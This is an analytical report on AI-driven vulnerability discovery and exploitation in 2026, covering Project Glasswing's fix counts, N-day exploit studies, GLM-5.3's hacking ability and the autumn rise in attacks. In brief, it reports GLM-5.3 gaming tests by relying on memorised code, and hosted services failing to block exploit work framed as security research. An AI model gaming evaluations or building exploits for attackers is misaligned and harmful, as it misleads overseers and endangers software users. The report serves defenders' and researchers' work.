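Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and says the first 50 or so organisations in the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and considered 400 of them serious.

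Anthropic did not publish how many of the 10,000 the partners had confirmed or fixed, but some partners gave their own figures. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release.

Much more is known about a separate search that Anthropic ran itself on open-source software. Claude produces a list of suspected flaws. Six outside security firms then check some of them, and either the firms or Anthropic report them to the people who maintain each project. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count on a public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the count as of May.

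| Stage of the open-source search | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752, all rated serious by the model | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not counted | Not counted |

By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Not all of these reports are among the 6,009 confirmed flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. It warns that these may include false alarms. Patched flaws may still put users at risk, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release a fix, and it notes that users may not have installed it.

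The main constraint on defenders is people's time. Somebody has to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report, and design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

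#### Disputes over the count

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has followed the project since April and thinks Anthropic's figures overstate its success. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a more detailed public list that accompanies the dashboard. In September, the ledger had shown 202 fixed flaws while the dashboard showed 421. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and hadn't reviewed it properly.

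The lower number spread quickly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported it as the result of seven months of Project Glasswing. It can't cover the whole project, because Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in a single version of Firefox. The ledger covers Anthropic's search of open-source software, and outsiders can't see most of the repairs partners make to their own products.

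VulnCheck's other complaints are harder to dismiss. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic says 94% of the findings its outside firms checked were real, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and bugs the maintainers don't intend to fix, so a real finding may not be worth a volunteer's time.

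Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which are examples of rediscovery. Anthropic still had tens of thousands of suspected flaws waiting for a human to check them.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI gives approved defenders access to its hacking models through a programme called Daybreak. By 3 September 2026, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That day OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security. It said the "defender's window" would not stay open indefinitely. By then anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for at least a few days, so defenders had already begun to lose their head start against much ordinary hacking.

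OpenAI's open-source programme, Patch the Planet, tries not to overwhelm maintainers with reports. Researchers from the security firm Trail of Bits and others check each finding, remove duplicates, and write and test a patch before they contact the project. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page showed that researchers had identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, and that maintainers had accepted 458 of them. Trail of Bits publishes slightly different totals of 2,036 potential bugs, 1,357 confirmed bugs and 466 accepted fixes.

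On either count, maintainers had accepted fixes for almost a quarter of the findings, about twice Anthropic's share. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic was reporting to ten times as many projects and the two companies may count findings differently. Still, a maintainer would plausibly deal faster with a report that comes with a tested fix. An accepted fix still has to go into a release.

Some repairs also need a lot of coordination. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* announcement of 21 October describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The maintainers wrote the fixes while companies such as Cloudflare prepared to protect websites before the flaws became public. Wiz, a cloud security company, had found the same flaws independently.

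OpenAI's largest numbers come from Codex Security, a tool that customers use on their own code. OpenAI reports that by 22 June, people had marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed, and the tool had automatically marked over 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI didn't say how serious the findings were. Customers using a similar tool from Anthropic patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic thinks this went faster than its open-source work mainly because companies were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

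Those customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Much of the repair work in 2026 therefore didn't depend on access to a restricted model. Mythos Preview could find subtler flaws, but many organisations hadn't yet fixed the ones that a public model could find.

### How much gets fixed in seven months

A simple calculation shows what a head start can achieve. Suppose defenders begin with a fixed list of known flaws and each month repair a constant share f of those that remain. After t months, the share still open is

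(1 − f)^t.

The table gives the results for head starts of four and seven months. Four months is roughly how long GLM-5.3 took to approach Mythos Preview.

| Share fixed each month | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months | Time to fix 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 87% | 79% | 5.7 years |
| 10% | 66% | 48% | 22 months |
| 20% | 41% | 21% | 10 months |
| 30% | 24% | 8% | 6.5 months |

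The monthly rate of 3.3% is a rough estimate from Anthropic's dashboard. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 more flaws, or about 99 a month, while an average of about 3,000 reported flaws remained open. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because some reports were mistaken and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. At anything like this pace, three more months of restriction would make little difference, and raising the rate to 20% would help far more.

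In reality the list also grows. Anthropic reported around 650 new flaws a month over the same period, so the number of open flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The flaws existed before anyone reported them, so this growth isn't necessarily bad. But maintainers can work steadily throughout a head start and still finish with a longer list than they started with.

The percentages also make the result look safer than it is, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. At a repair rate of 20% a month, each flaw has a 79% chance of being fixed within seven months. If a program has ten such flaws and the repairs are independent, the chance that all ten are fixed is 0.79^10, or a little under 10%. Maintainers can reduce the risk by repairing the most dangerous flaws first if they can tell which those are, but Claude's severity ratings seem to be a poor guide.

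Then users have to install the fixes. If 79% of the flaws have a fix and each fix is installed on 80% of machines, the average machine is still vulnerable to 37% of the flaws.

Installing fixes can be the hardest part of defenders' work. The programmer jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, points out that critical systems often need an in-person visit or a carefully staged update that avoids interrupting service. A repaired version of Linux also doesn't protect a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012.

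### The patch gap

Even a browser that updates itself leaves users exposed for a while after a flaw is fixed. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix as soon as a programmer adds it to the public code. Users don't get the fix until Mozilla releases the next version and they restart the browser. Until then, attackers can use the fix to find the flaw.

Turning a published fix into an attack used to take skilled people a long time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In 2020, the security firm Mandiant looked at 25 flaws that were attacked after a fix was published and found that attackers had needed a month or more for 16 of them. A company that took three weeks to install an update was usually protected before the attacks began.

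#### Anthropic's study of published fixes

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much faster an AI model can exploit "N-day" flaws, which have been public for some number of days. They gave Anthropic's models 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Half of the fixes had been in the public code for at least 19 days before reaching users.

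Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the next best model, produced two. Xiao and colleagues attacked this component by itself. The whole browser has further protections, so none of the eight exploits was a complete attack on a Firefox user.

They also tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes for the core of Windows, which Microsoft releases without its source code. The model built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. An attacker would first need some other way onto the machine. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, assuming a human attacker with limited time, but the model crashed Windows with 13 of those 14.

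Xiao and colleagues compared these speeds with Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates for companies and is fairly quick by industry standards. Autopatch takes about a week to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart on day 11.

#### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

When Anthropic published that study in June, an attacker would have needed access to Mythos Preview to reproduce its results. By October, an attacker could download a similar model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. This time the model attacked the whole browser. It built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

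The attack worked on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each version cost about $1,000 in computing to attack. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest success took 12 hours.

The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic environment for the attacks, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal would also have to do some of this preparation, but only once, and could then attack each new version for the lower price.

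Attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox relied not only on the published fixes but also on a separate, undisclosed flaw that got them past the browser's remaining protections. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the patch to make similar attacks harder. The experiment therefore shows only that anyone with $1,000 could break into Firefox for about six weeks, because the undisclosed flaw stayed unpatched long enough to combine with a series of public ones.

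Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, since a better model or better instructions might have worked. But the result suggests that an open-weight model may be unable to break a well-defended program even if it can break a comparable one.

The researchers ran GLM-5.3 through services from companies including Z.ai, the model's developer, and none of them blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but a criminal could describe it that way too.

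#### What the patch gap means for a head start

Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, so a programme such as Glasswing could in principle do harm if it produced thousands of fixes that users were slow to install. The risk depends on when the fixes come out. When Mozilla shipped its 271 fixes in the spring, few attackers had a model that could turn them into exploits in a day. By October anyone could download such a model. A fix released early in the delay has time to reach users before these models are widely available, but attackers may be able to exploit one released at the end on the day it comes out.

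Vendors can shorten the gap. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, though even a week is long compared with 12 hours. Ament and colleagues also suggest that developers keep security fixes out of the public code until they are ready to ship. This is security through obscurity, but the secrecy is needed for only a few days, until an update fixes the flaw. This approach may not work as well for programs whose source code is private, because models are getting better at reading compiled code, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

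Defenders also have to choose how long to keep an unfixed flaw secret. The usual limit is 90 days. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to cut this to 30 days for serious flaws, starting in January 2027. Secrecy protects users less once a free model can find the same flaw, so a shorter limit is reasonable, but it will put more pressure on maintainers who already can't keep up.

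Faster patching can't help devices that nobody can update. Xiao and colleagues offer little for these beyond a warning that medical devices and industrial controls will become more exposed. For newer software, they recommend removing whole classes of flaws at once, for example by rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Such a repair gives attackers much less to learn from than a patch for a single bug, but it can take years.

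### Biology has no patch

The other misuse that worries developers most is help with biological weapons. A delay helps defenders quite differently there, because nobody can give people immunity the way Mozilla can send a browser repair to about 200 million people within days.

A vaccine is the nearest equivalent. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Manufacturing enough for everyone took much longer. A four-month head start would end before most vaccine projects had properly begun.

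Toner, who says she isn't an expert on the subject, suggests several things that governments could do with a buffer:

- They could require companies that make DNA to order to check what customers are asking for and who they are.
- They could pay for vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many different viruses, and for factories that can switch quickly to a new one.
- They could stockpile masks and other protective equipment.
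- They could expand the monitoring that detects an outbreak early.

Some defenses take much longer than others to put in place. A government can buy masks in a few months. Screening of DNA orders could also start fairly soon, because it needs rules and software rather than a scientific breakthrough. But it has the same weakness as restricting models, because an attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't check. A universal flu vaccine might take a decade, if it is possible at all.

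So in biology, starting early matters more than extending the delay by a month or two. Toner points to an OpenAI document that described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. She thinks this was enough of a forecast and that the buffer had already begun. Most of these measures would also help against natural epidemics, which makes them easier to justify even if the forecast turns out to be wrong, whereas patching a flaw that no attacker would have found has no such side benefit.

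A restriction on a model that could help someone make a pathogen also has no obvious end point. The model would stay dangerous until vaccines, screening and detection had all improved a great deal, so its developer would have to restrict it for years while the cost of building another one fell. By contrast, releasing Mythos Preview to everyone does less damage once most people have installed the fixes for the flaws it can find.

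### Leaving the knowledge out

Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by removing dangerous material from the training data. A model that never learned the relevant biology might be safe to publish. This filtering is more promising for biology than for hacking. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general programming ability, which no developer would want to remove, while knowledge about particular pathogens takes up a much smaller and more recognisable part of the training text.

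In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the text they used to train language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times better than existing methods that add safeguards to a finished model. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

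However, this protection had a major limitation. The models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool, because filtering removes knowledge from a model but not its ability to process the text it is given. Filtering would stop someone who depends on the model for the facts, but not someone who already has the right documents and wants help with them.

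*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. Black and colleagues trained it further on 110 viruses that infect people, and it got better at making predictions about related viruses that weren't among them. The recovered ability was modest, but the extra training was also small compared with the original training.

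The two results are compatible. Excluding the material from training data seems to work for a while against someone with limited data and compute, but less well as they get more of either. It may also become less effective as models improve, because a more capable model can work out more from the ordinary biology that remains in its training data. A single developer can also undo it by leaving the material in and publishing the weights.

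## Did attacks increase once comparable models were free to download?

Reported attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026, soon after GLM-5.3 became free to download. Comparing attacks before and after the release doesn't isolate its effect, because other conditions changed in the same months. Most of the published figures also don't show whether the attackers used a model, or which one.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks and gave access only to selected security partners. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (DeepLearning.AI). That was around the end of August,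 nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the free download led to more attacks, the increase should have begun in September or later.

GLM-5.3 is also fairly cheap to run. It has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte each the weights would fit on five H100 chips. Renting all five would cost about $500 a day at the price Interconnects gave in April.

In the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai explains that it started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, made every improvement through later training, and saw hacking ability develop faster than it had expected. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 from June, so another well-equipped group could have tried something similar without waiting for Z.ai.

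### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

Z.ai compared its model with Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic released to vetted users in June. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks, completing 130 attack-development tasks in six hours while Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai had a commercial reason to make its model look as good as Anthropic's, so the attack-development result is more believable than the CyberGym result.

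ExploitBench allows a more direct comparison with Mythos Preview. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built this test from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns up to 16 points per flaw, with full marks for making the program run code the attacker chooses. gentic.news gives the Carnegie Mellon results for Mythos Preview. The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the results from Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, and the scores from Z.ai and CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

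| Model | Tester | Average score out of 16 | Flaws where it reached the highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints | Carnegie Mellon | 9.90 | 21 |
| Mythos Preview, without hints | Carnegie Mellon | 9.55 | – |
| GLM-5.3, best of three attempts | CAISI | About 9.8 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | About 8.70 | – |
| GLM-5.3, one attempt | Japan's institute | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japan's institute | 5.22 | 1 |
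| GLM-5.2, one attempt | Japan's institute | 3.37 | 0 |

By the Japanese figures, GLM-5.3's average was 87% of what Mythos Preview scored without hints. The gap is much wider in the last column, which matters more to someone who needs a finished exploit. It counts the flaws on which a model reached the highest tier, where it can run code of its choice or at least control which instruction the program carries out next. GLM-5.3 reached this tier on eight flaws and Mythos Preview on 21, although the hints probably account for some of the difference. Keeping the best of three attempts raises CAISI's average for GLM-5.3, which looks level with Mythos Preview's.

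The Japanese testers nearly reached the opposite conclusion, because GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points in their first run, less than the older GLM-5.2. They found in the logs that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that scores an exploit, so any working exploits it had written would have received no points. The testers changed three settings that controlled how the model received its own earlier reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. They don't know which change made the difference. On 2 October, after testing GLM-5.2, they had reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, but that finding was out of date four weeks later.

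The institute seems to have had the least to gain from any particular result. It wanted to help companies decide which flaws to fix first, and it was careful about what its test could show. The exploits worked against V8 alone, without the browser's other protections. The flaws were already public, so GLM-5.3 might have seen the fixes or even the exploits during training. The test cost about $679. gentic.news puts a run with Mythos Preview at $36,428, more than fifty times as much, though the number of attempts may have differed.

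Anthropic's own comparison, from 29 September, found the two models closer. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Anthropic had predicted in April that others would soon catch up, so the result supported its case for restricting Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also sells competing models, and it gains little commercially by announcing that a free model nearly matches one of its best.

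CAISI had published its assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI as judging GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China over AI, so it could have a motive to exaggerate the danger of a Chinese model or to play down its quality.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from mistakes. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In those three, it used access to one application to reach internal services and coordinated actions across several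 machines. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular can gain customers from alarming results, but it also published a reason to trust some of its scores less.

That reason came from a separate test, in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot the change, but this helps much less with a real flaw that was already in the original. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorization affects comparisons between open and closed models less than it affects the absolute scores.

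"At least once" is also a lenient standard, because repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. A low rate may be enough for an attacker with many possible victims, but an attacker targeting one company risks alerting it with each failure.

Based on these tests, GLM-5.3 can fairly be called comparable to Mythos Preview for writing many ordinary exploits, though it was weaker on the hardest ones. Barry put it six to seven months behind closed models by October. Its safeguards were weak.

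### What people reported that autumn

The most widely discussed event was a wave of vulnerability disclosures in October. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, discusses it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, a post of 30 October. He says people had begun to call the month "Black October" the week before, after critical flaws were disclosed in products including GitLab and the programming language PHP. He describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but doesn't tie it to a particular model. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but cautions that the crypto industry has always had many hacks.

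CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in attacks since September. The agency said attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to AI models. Resold access is generally to a hosted service, so the agency's explanation covers both open and hosted models, and it didn't say how many attackers used each. It added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

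According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, October would have ended with about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the monthly figure in spring. Many of these breaches are suspected to involve AI, but that includes both open-weight and closed models.

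According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. This warning was also about AI in general. It shows that attackers were trying, but not how often they succeeded or whether they would have tried without AI.

There is some direct evidence that criminals run open-weight models. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers who installed such models on cloud computers they had hijacked. These attackers didn't have to pay for chips or open an account with a hosting company, two obstacles that might otherwise have held them back. But a few such reports aren't enough to establish how much of the autumn's increase came from downloaded models.

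### Other explanations for the rise

A count of vulnerabilities is a particularly poor measure of attacks, because defenders were looking for vulnerabilities too. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai used its new model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them around 40 years old. According to the website traeai, Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans other people's code for flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI were running large searches as well. One of October's most alarming disclosures, the PHP flaws behind part of "Black October", probably resulted from defensive work, since these seem to be the flaws that OpenAI and the PHP maintainers had spent two months fixing before announcing them on 21 October.

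Defensive work can still lead to attacks. By autumn, attackers had a free model that could turn some published fixes into exploits, as Epoch AI demonstrated with Firefox. Part of the rise could therefore come from the fixes and the free model together, and it would be hard to tell how much each contributed.

Breach reports are closer to what matters, but they depend on people noticing and reporting a break-in. After months of news about AI hacking, companies may have checked their systems more carefully and found intruders who had been there since the spring. A single break-in at a supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports. Either effect alone could explain a good part of an eightfold increase, but probably not all of it. The label "AI-enabled" is even less reliable, because investigators are more likely to look for signs of AI once people expect to find them.

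Attackers were also using closed models well before August. The young man whose files OALABS studied broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and needed little skill to do it, so a hosted service with safeguards could already give a beginner substantial help. Identifying the model behind an attack usually requires the attacker's records, and OALABS knew which models he had used only after it obtained his. A victim's logs would probably have contained the commands that reached its machines but not which model had written them.

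Suppose investigators did identify N attacks that used open-weight models. Some share s of the attackers would have managed the same attacks with a closed model or an older open-weight one. The number of attacks that the new free download actually added would then be

N × (1 − s).

If there were 300 such attacks and 80% of them would have happened without the download (s = 80%), the download would have added only 60. The autumn reports give neither number. The OALABS case suggests that s could be high for simple break-ins, since a patient beginner could get a hosted model to help. It is probably lower for people who would have avoided a service that records what they do.

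In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe says he thinks this last group is important. He acknowledges that Anthropic had already documented attacks by people using Claude, including an espionage campaign. But he expects private models to change criminal work much more, by letting a few people manage teams of hacking agents that no developer can watch. He thinks GLM-5.2 was already good enough for this. If he is right, the important date is June, when Z.ai released that model, and the comparison of Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3 matters little.

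The British agency's remarks give Saxe some support. If good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw, few of them can have needed a model as good as Mythos Preview. Older models could already exploit well-known flaws that companies had neglected to patch. But the agency dated the rise to September, soon after the release of GLM-5.3 and almost three months after GLM-5.2. The timing isn't decisive, because criminals need time to build tools around a new model. That delay could also mean that the September attacks relied on GLM-5.2 and the full effect of GLM-5.3 came later.

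### Would an open-weight Mythos have been tolerable in April?

On 6 October, Lambert wrote that if Mythos Preview had accidentally become an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", which is a much stronger claim than that restricting models is futile. He expected that there would have been more security incidents and that society would have been worse off, but through an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been free to download for over a month and little seemed to have changed. Blanco likewise reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by then.

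Lambert was arguing against people who had predicted something worse. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that attackers would have previously unknown exploits for essentially all software, causing "chaos". Anthropic warned more vaguely that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Lambert considered these claims a falsifiable prediction that open-weight models would cripple computer systems on an unprecedented scale, and he expected it to prove false.

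A less dramatic forecast held up better. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted on 28 April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months. The British agency described familiar attacks that good practice would have stopped, which fits this forecast well and the idea of a new class of weapon much less well.

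The disclosures that gave Black October its name came within three weeks of Lambert's post, and the British agency later dated the rise in attacks to September, before he wrote it. He could therefore conclude very little from a month without public attributions. Investigations take time, victims often keep quiet, and developers receive no record of how downloaded models are used.

On 25 October, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong. Their other questions, listed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), included why security experts talked about the events so differently from AI experts, and what would change their own minds. Five days later, Lambert largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it" and noted that he was not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for what he now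 described as an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had spoken reasonably about a new period of instability.

Some of Lambert's critics had objected that AI safety researchers never predicted a true disaster. Wiblin's remark shows that at least one prominent person came close to predicting one. But an acceleration can be very harmful without being a disaster, and a Japanese company that suffered one of the October breaches would not call the result fine. Lambert's wording made it easy to confuse serious harm with disaster.

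Lambert argued more convincingly that an exploit alone does not cause harm. The attack that Epoch AI built against Firefox works only if somebody visits the attacker's website, so a criminal still has to attract victims and then find a way to profit from the stolen files. Lambert also thinks open-weight models help balance attack and defence, since defenders can use them too. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but conclude that it significantly increases what malicious people can do.

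Lambert's claim is weak mainly because he used events in September to judge what would have happened in April. By the time anyone could download GLM-5.3, defenders had had almost five months with Mythos Preview. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox that attackers could have found with the model in April. GLM-5.3 was also worse than Mythos Preview at the hardest exploits. A completely quiet autumn could have meant either that Mythos Preview was never very dangerous or that the defenders' head start had worked.

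Lambert could fairly reply that few flaws were fixed during the head start. Even by November, open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If attackers could find the rest with a free model and the internet still worked, repairs can't fully explain why it did. The argument is weaker for browsers and operating systems, where companies repaired their own products much faster.

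By early December, the public evidence looked more like the acceleration Lambert described than the chaos Mowshowitz described. But "acceleration" understates a possible eightfold increase in reported breaches, and three months is a short time to judge by.

### What evidence could settle it

Monthly figures from a single source would help most. The two Japanese numbers fit a steady increase as well as a sudden one. If breach reports had grown by 41% every month from 200 in April, they would also have reached about 1,600 in October, with about 570 in July, before anyone outside Z.ai and its partners could use GLM-5.3. If there were still only about 200 in July and August, the evidence that the free download caused the increase would be much stronger. A rise that began in late June would point to GLM-5.2 instead. The figures would need to show when each break-in happened, because it may be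 reported months later.

Investigators could also publish which flaws the attackers used. Security teams already keep a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which is a better guide to harm than the total number disclosed. Researchers could test whether GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and the closed models on sale at the time can exploit each flaw on the list. If GLM-5.2 could exploit nearly all of them, a longer restriction on Mythos Preview would have prevented few of these attacks. If only GLM-5.3 and the best restricted models could, the case for keeping such models away from criminals would be much stronger.

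Investigators need the attacker's files or help from AI companies to find out which model an attacker used. Anthropic and OpenAI could search their logs for commands that victims recorded. A match would show that the attacker used a hosted model, perhaps through resold access. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that the attacker used a downloaded model, since the attacker could have used another company's service or written the commands without AI.

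The two sides need to agree on what would count as severe. Lambert suggests a useful boundary between technology companies having to work especially hard to keep people secure and public infrastructure going down. Long power cuts or hospital closures that investigators traced to a downloaded model would be strong evidence against his view. If breaches kept rising but rarely interrupted essential services, his opponents would have to admit that their strongest warnings were wrong, even if the total damage was very large. Attacks can also be compared before and after 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published, but the effects of GLM-5.3 are still unfolding, so it will be difficult to separate the two.

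## What does restricted access cost, and what are the alternatives?

Nobody can yet say how many attacks the restriction on Mythos Preview prevented, but its drawbacks are easier to identify. Many defenders couldn't use the model, outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claims about it, and Anthropic decided who would get help first despite having a commercial interest.

### Defenders without access

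Bruce Schneier and David Lie, writing on Schneier on Security in April 2026, worried most about specialised software. AI models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. Schneier and Lie expected Mythos Preview to do worse on industrial controls, medical devices and regional banking systems. But an attacker who knew one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacked. The roughly 50 organisations with access can't employ everyone who could supply that knowledge for defenders, so Schneier and Lie wanted academics and specialists to have access too. One reader objected that abuse would become more likely once professors started sharing the model with their graduate students.

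Most companies may not have needed Mythos Preview. The security executive Phil Venables says in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that a company without it could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on its own code and would still find "a ton of vulnerabilities". Schneier and Lie note that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Aisle already knew those programs contained flaws.

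Venables' advice suits a company that writes its own software and has people to fix it. A hospital mostly buys its equipment and may have neither the source code nor the staff, so access to Mythos Preview would have helped it little. The hospital depends on manufacturers getting access and issuing fixes. According to CGNET's *Mythos*, Anthropic offered open-source maintainers access through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, though many were short of time to fix what the model found.

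The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the June directive showed foreign customers that the US could cut them off at will, which may push them towards Chinese models. A hospital abroad, for example, could lose its best security tool because of a dispute in Washington.

The restricted model also led at least one organisation to try to protect its own code by hiding it. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, closed public access to some of its code after Project Glasswing participants reported vulnerabilities in it. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* describes the British government guidance that rejected this approach and reaffirmed that publicly funded code should be open by default. Closing the code did not remove copies people had already made, and the flaws still needed fixing.

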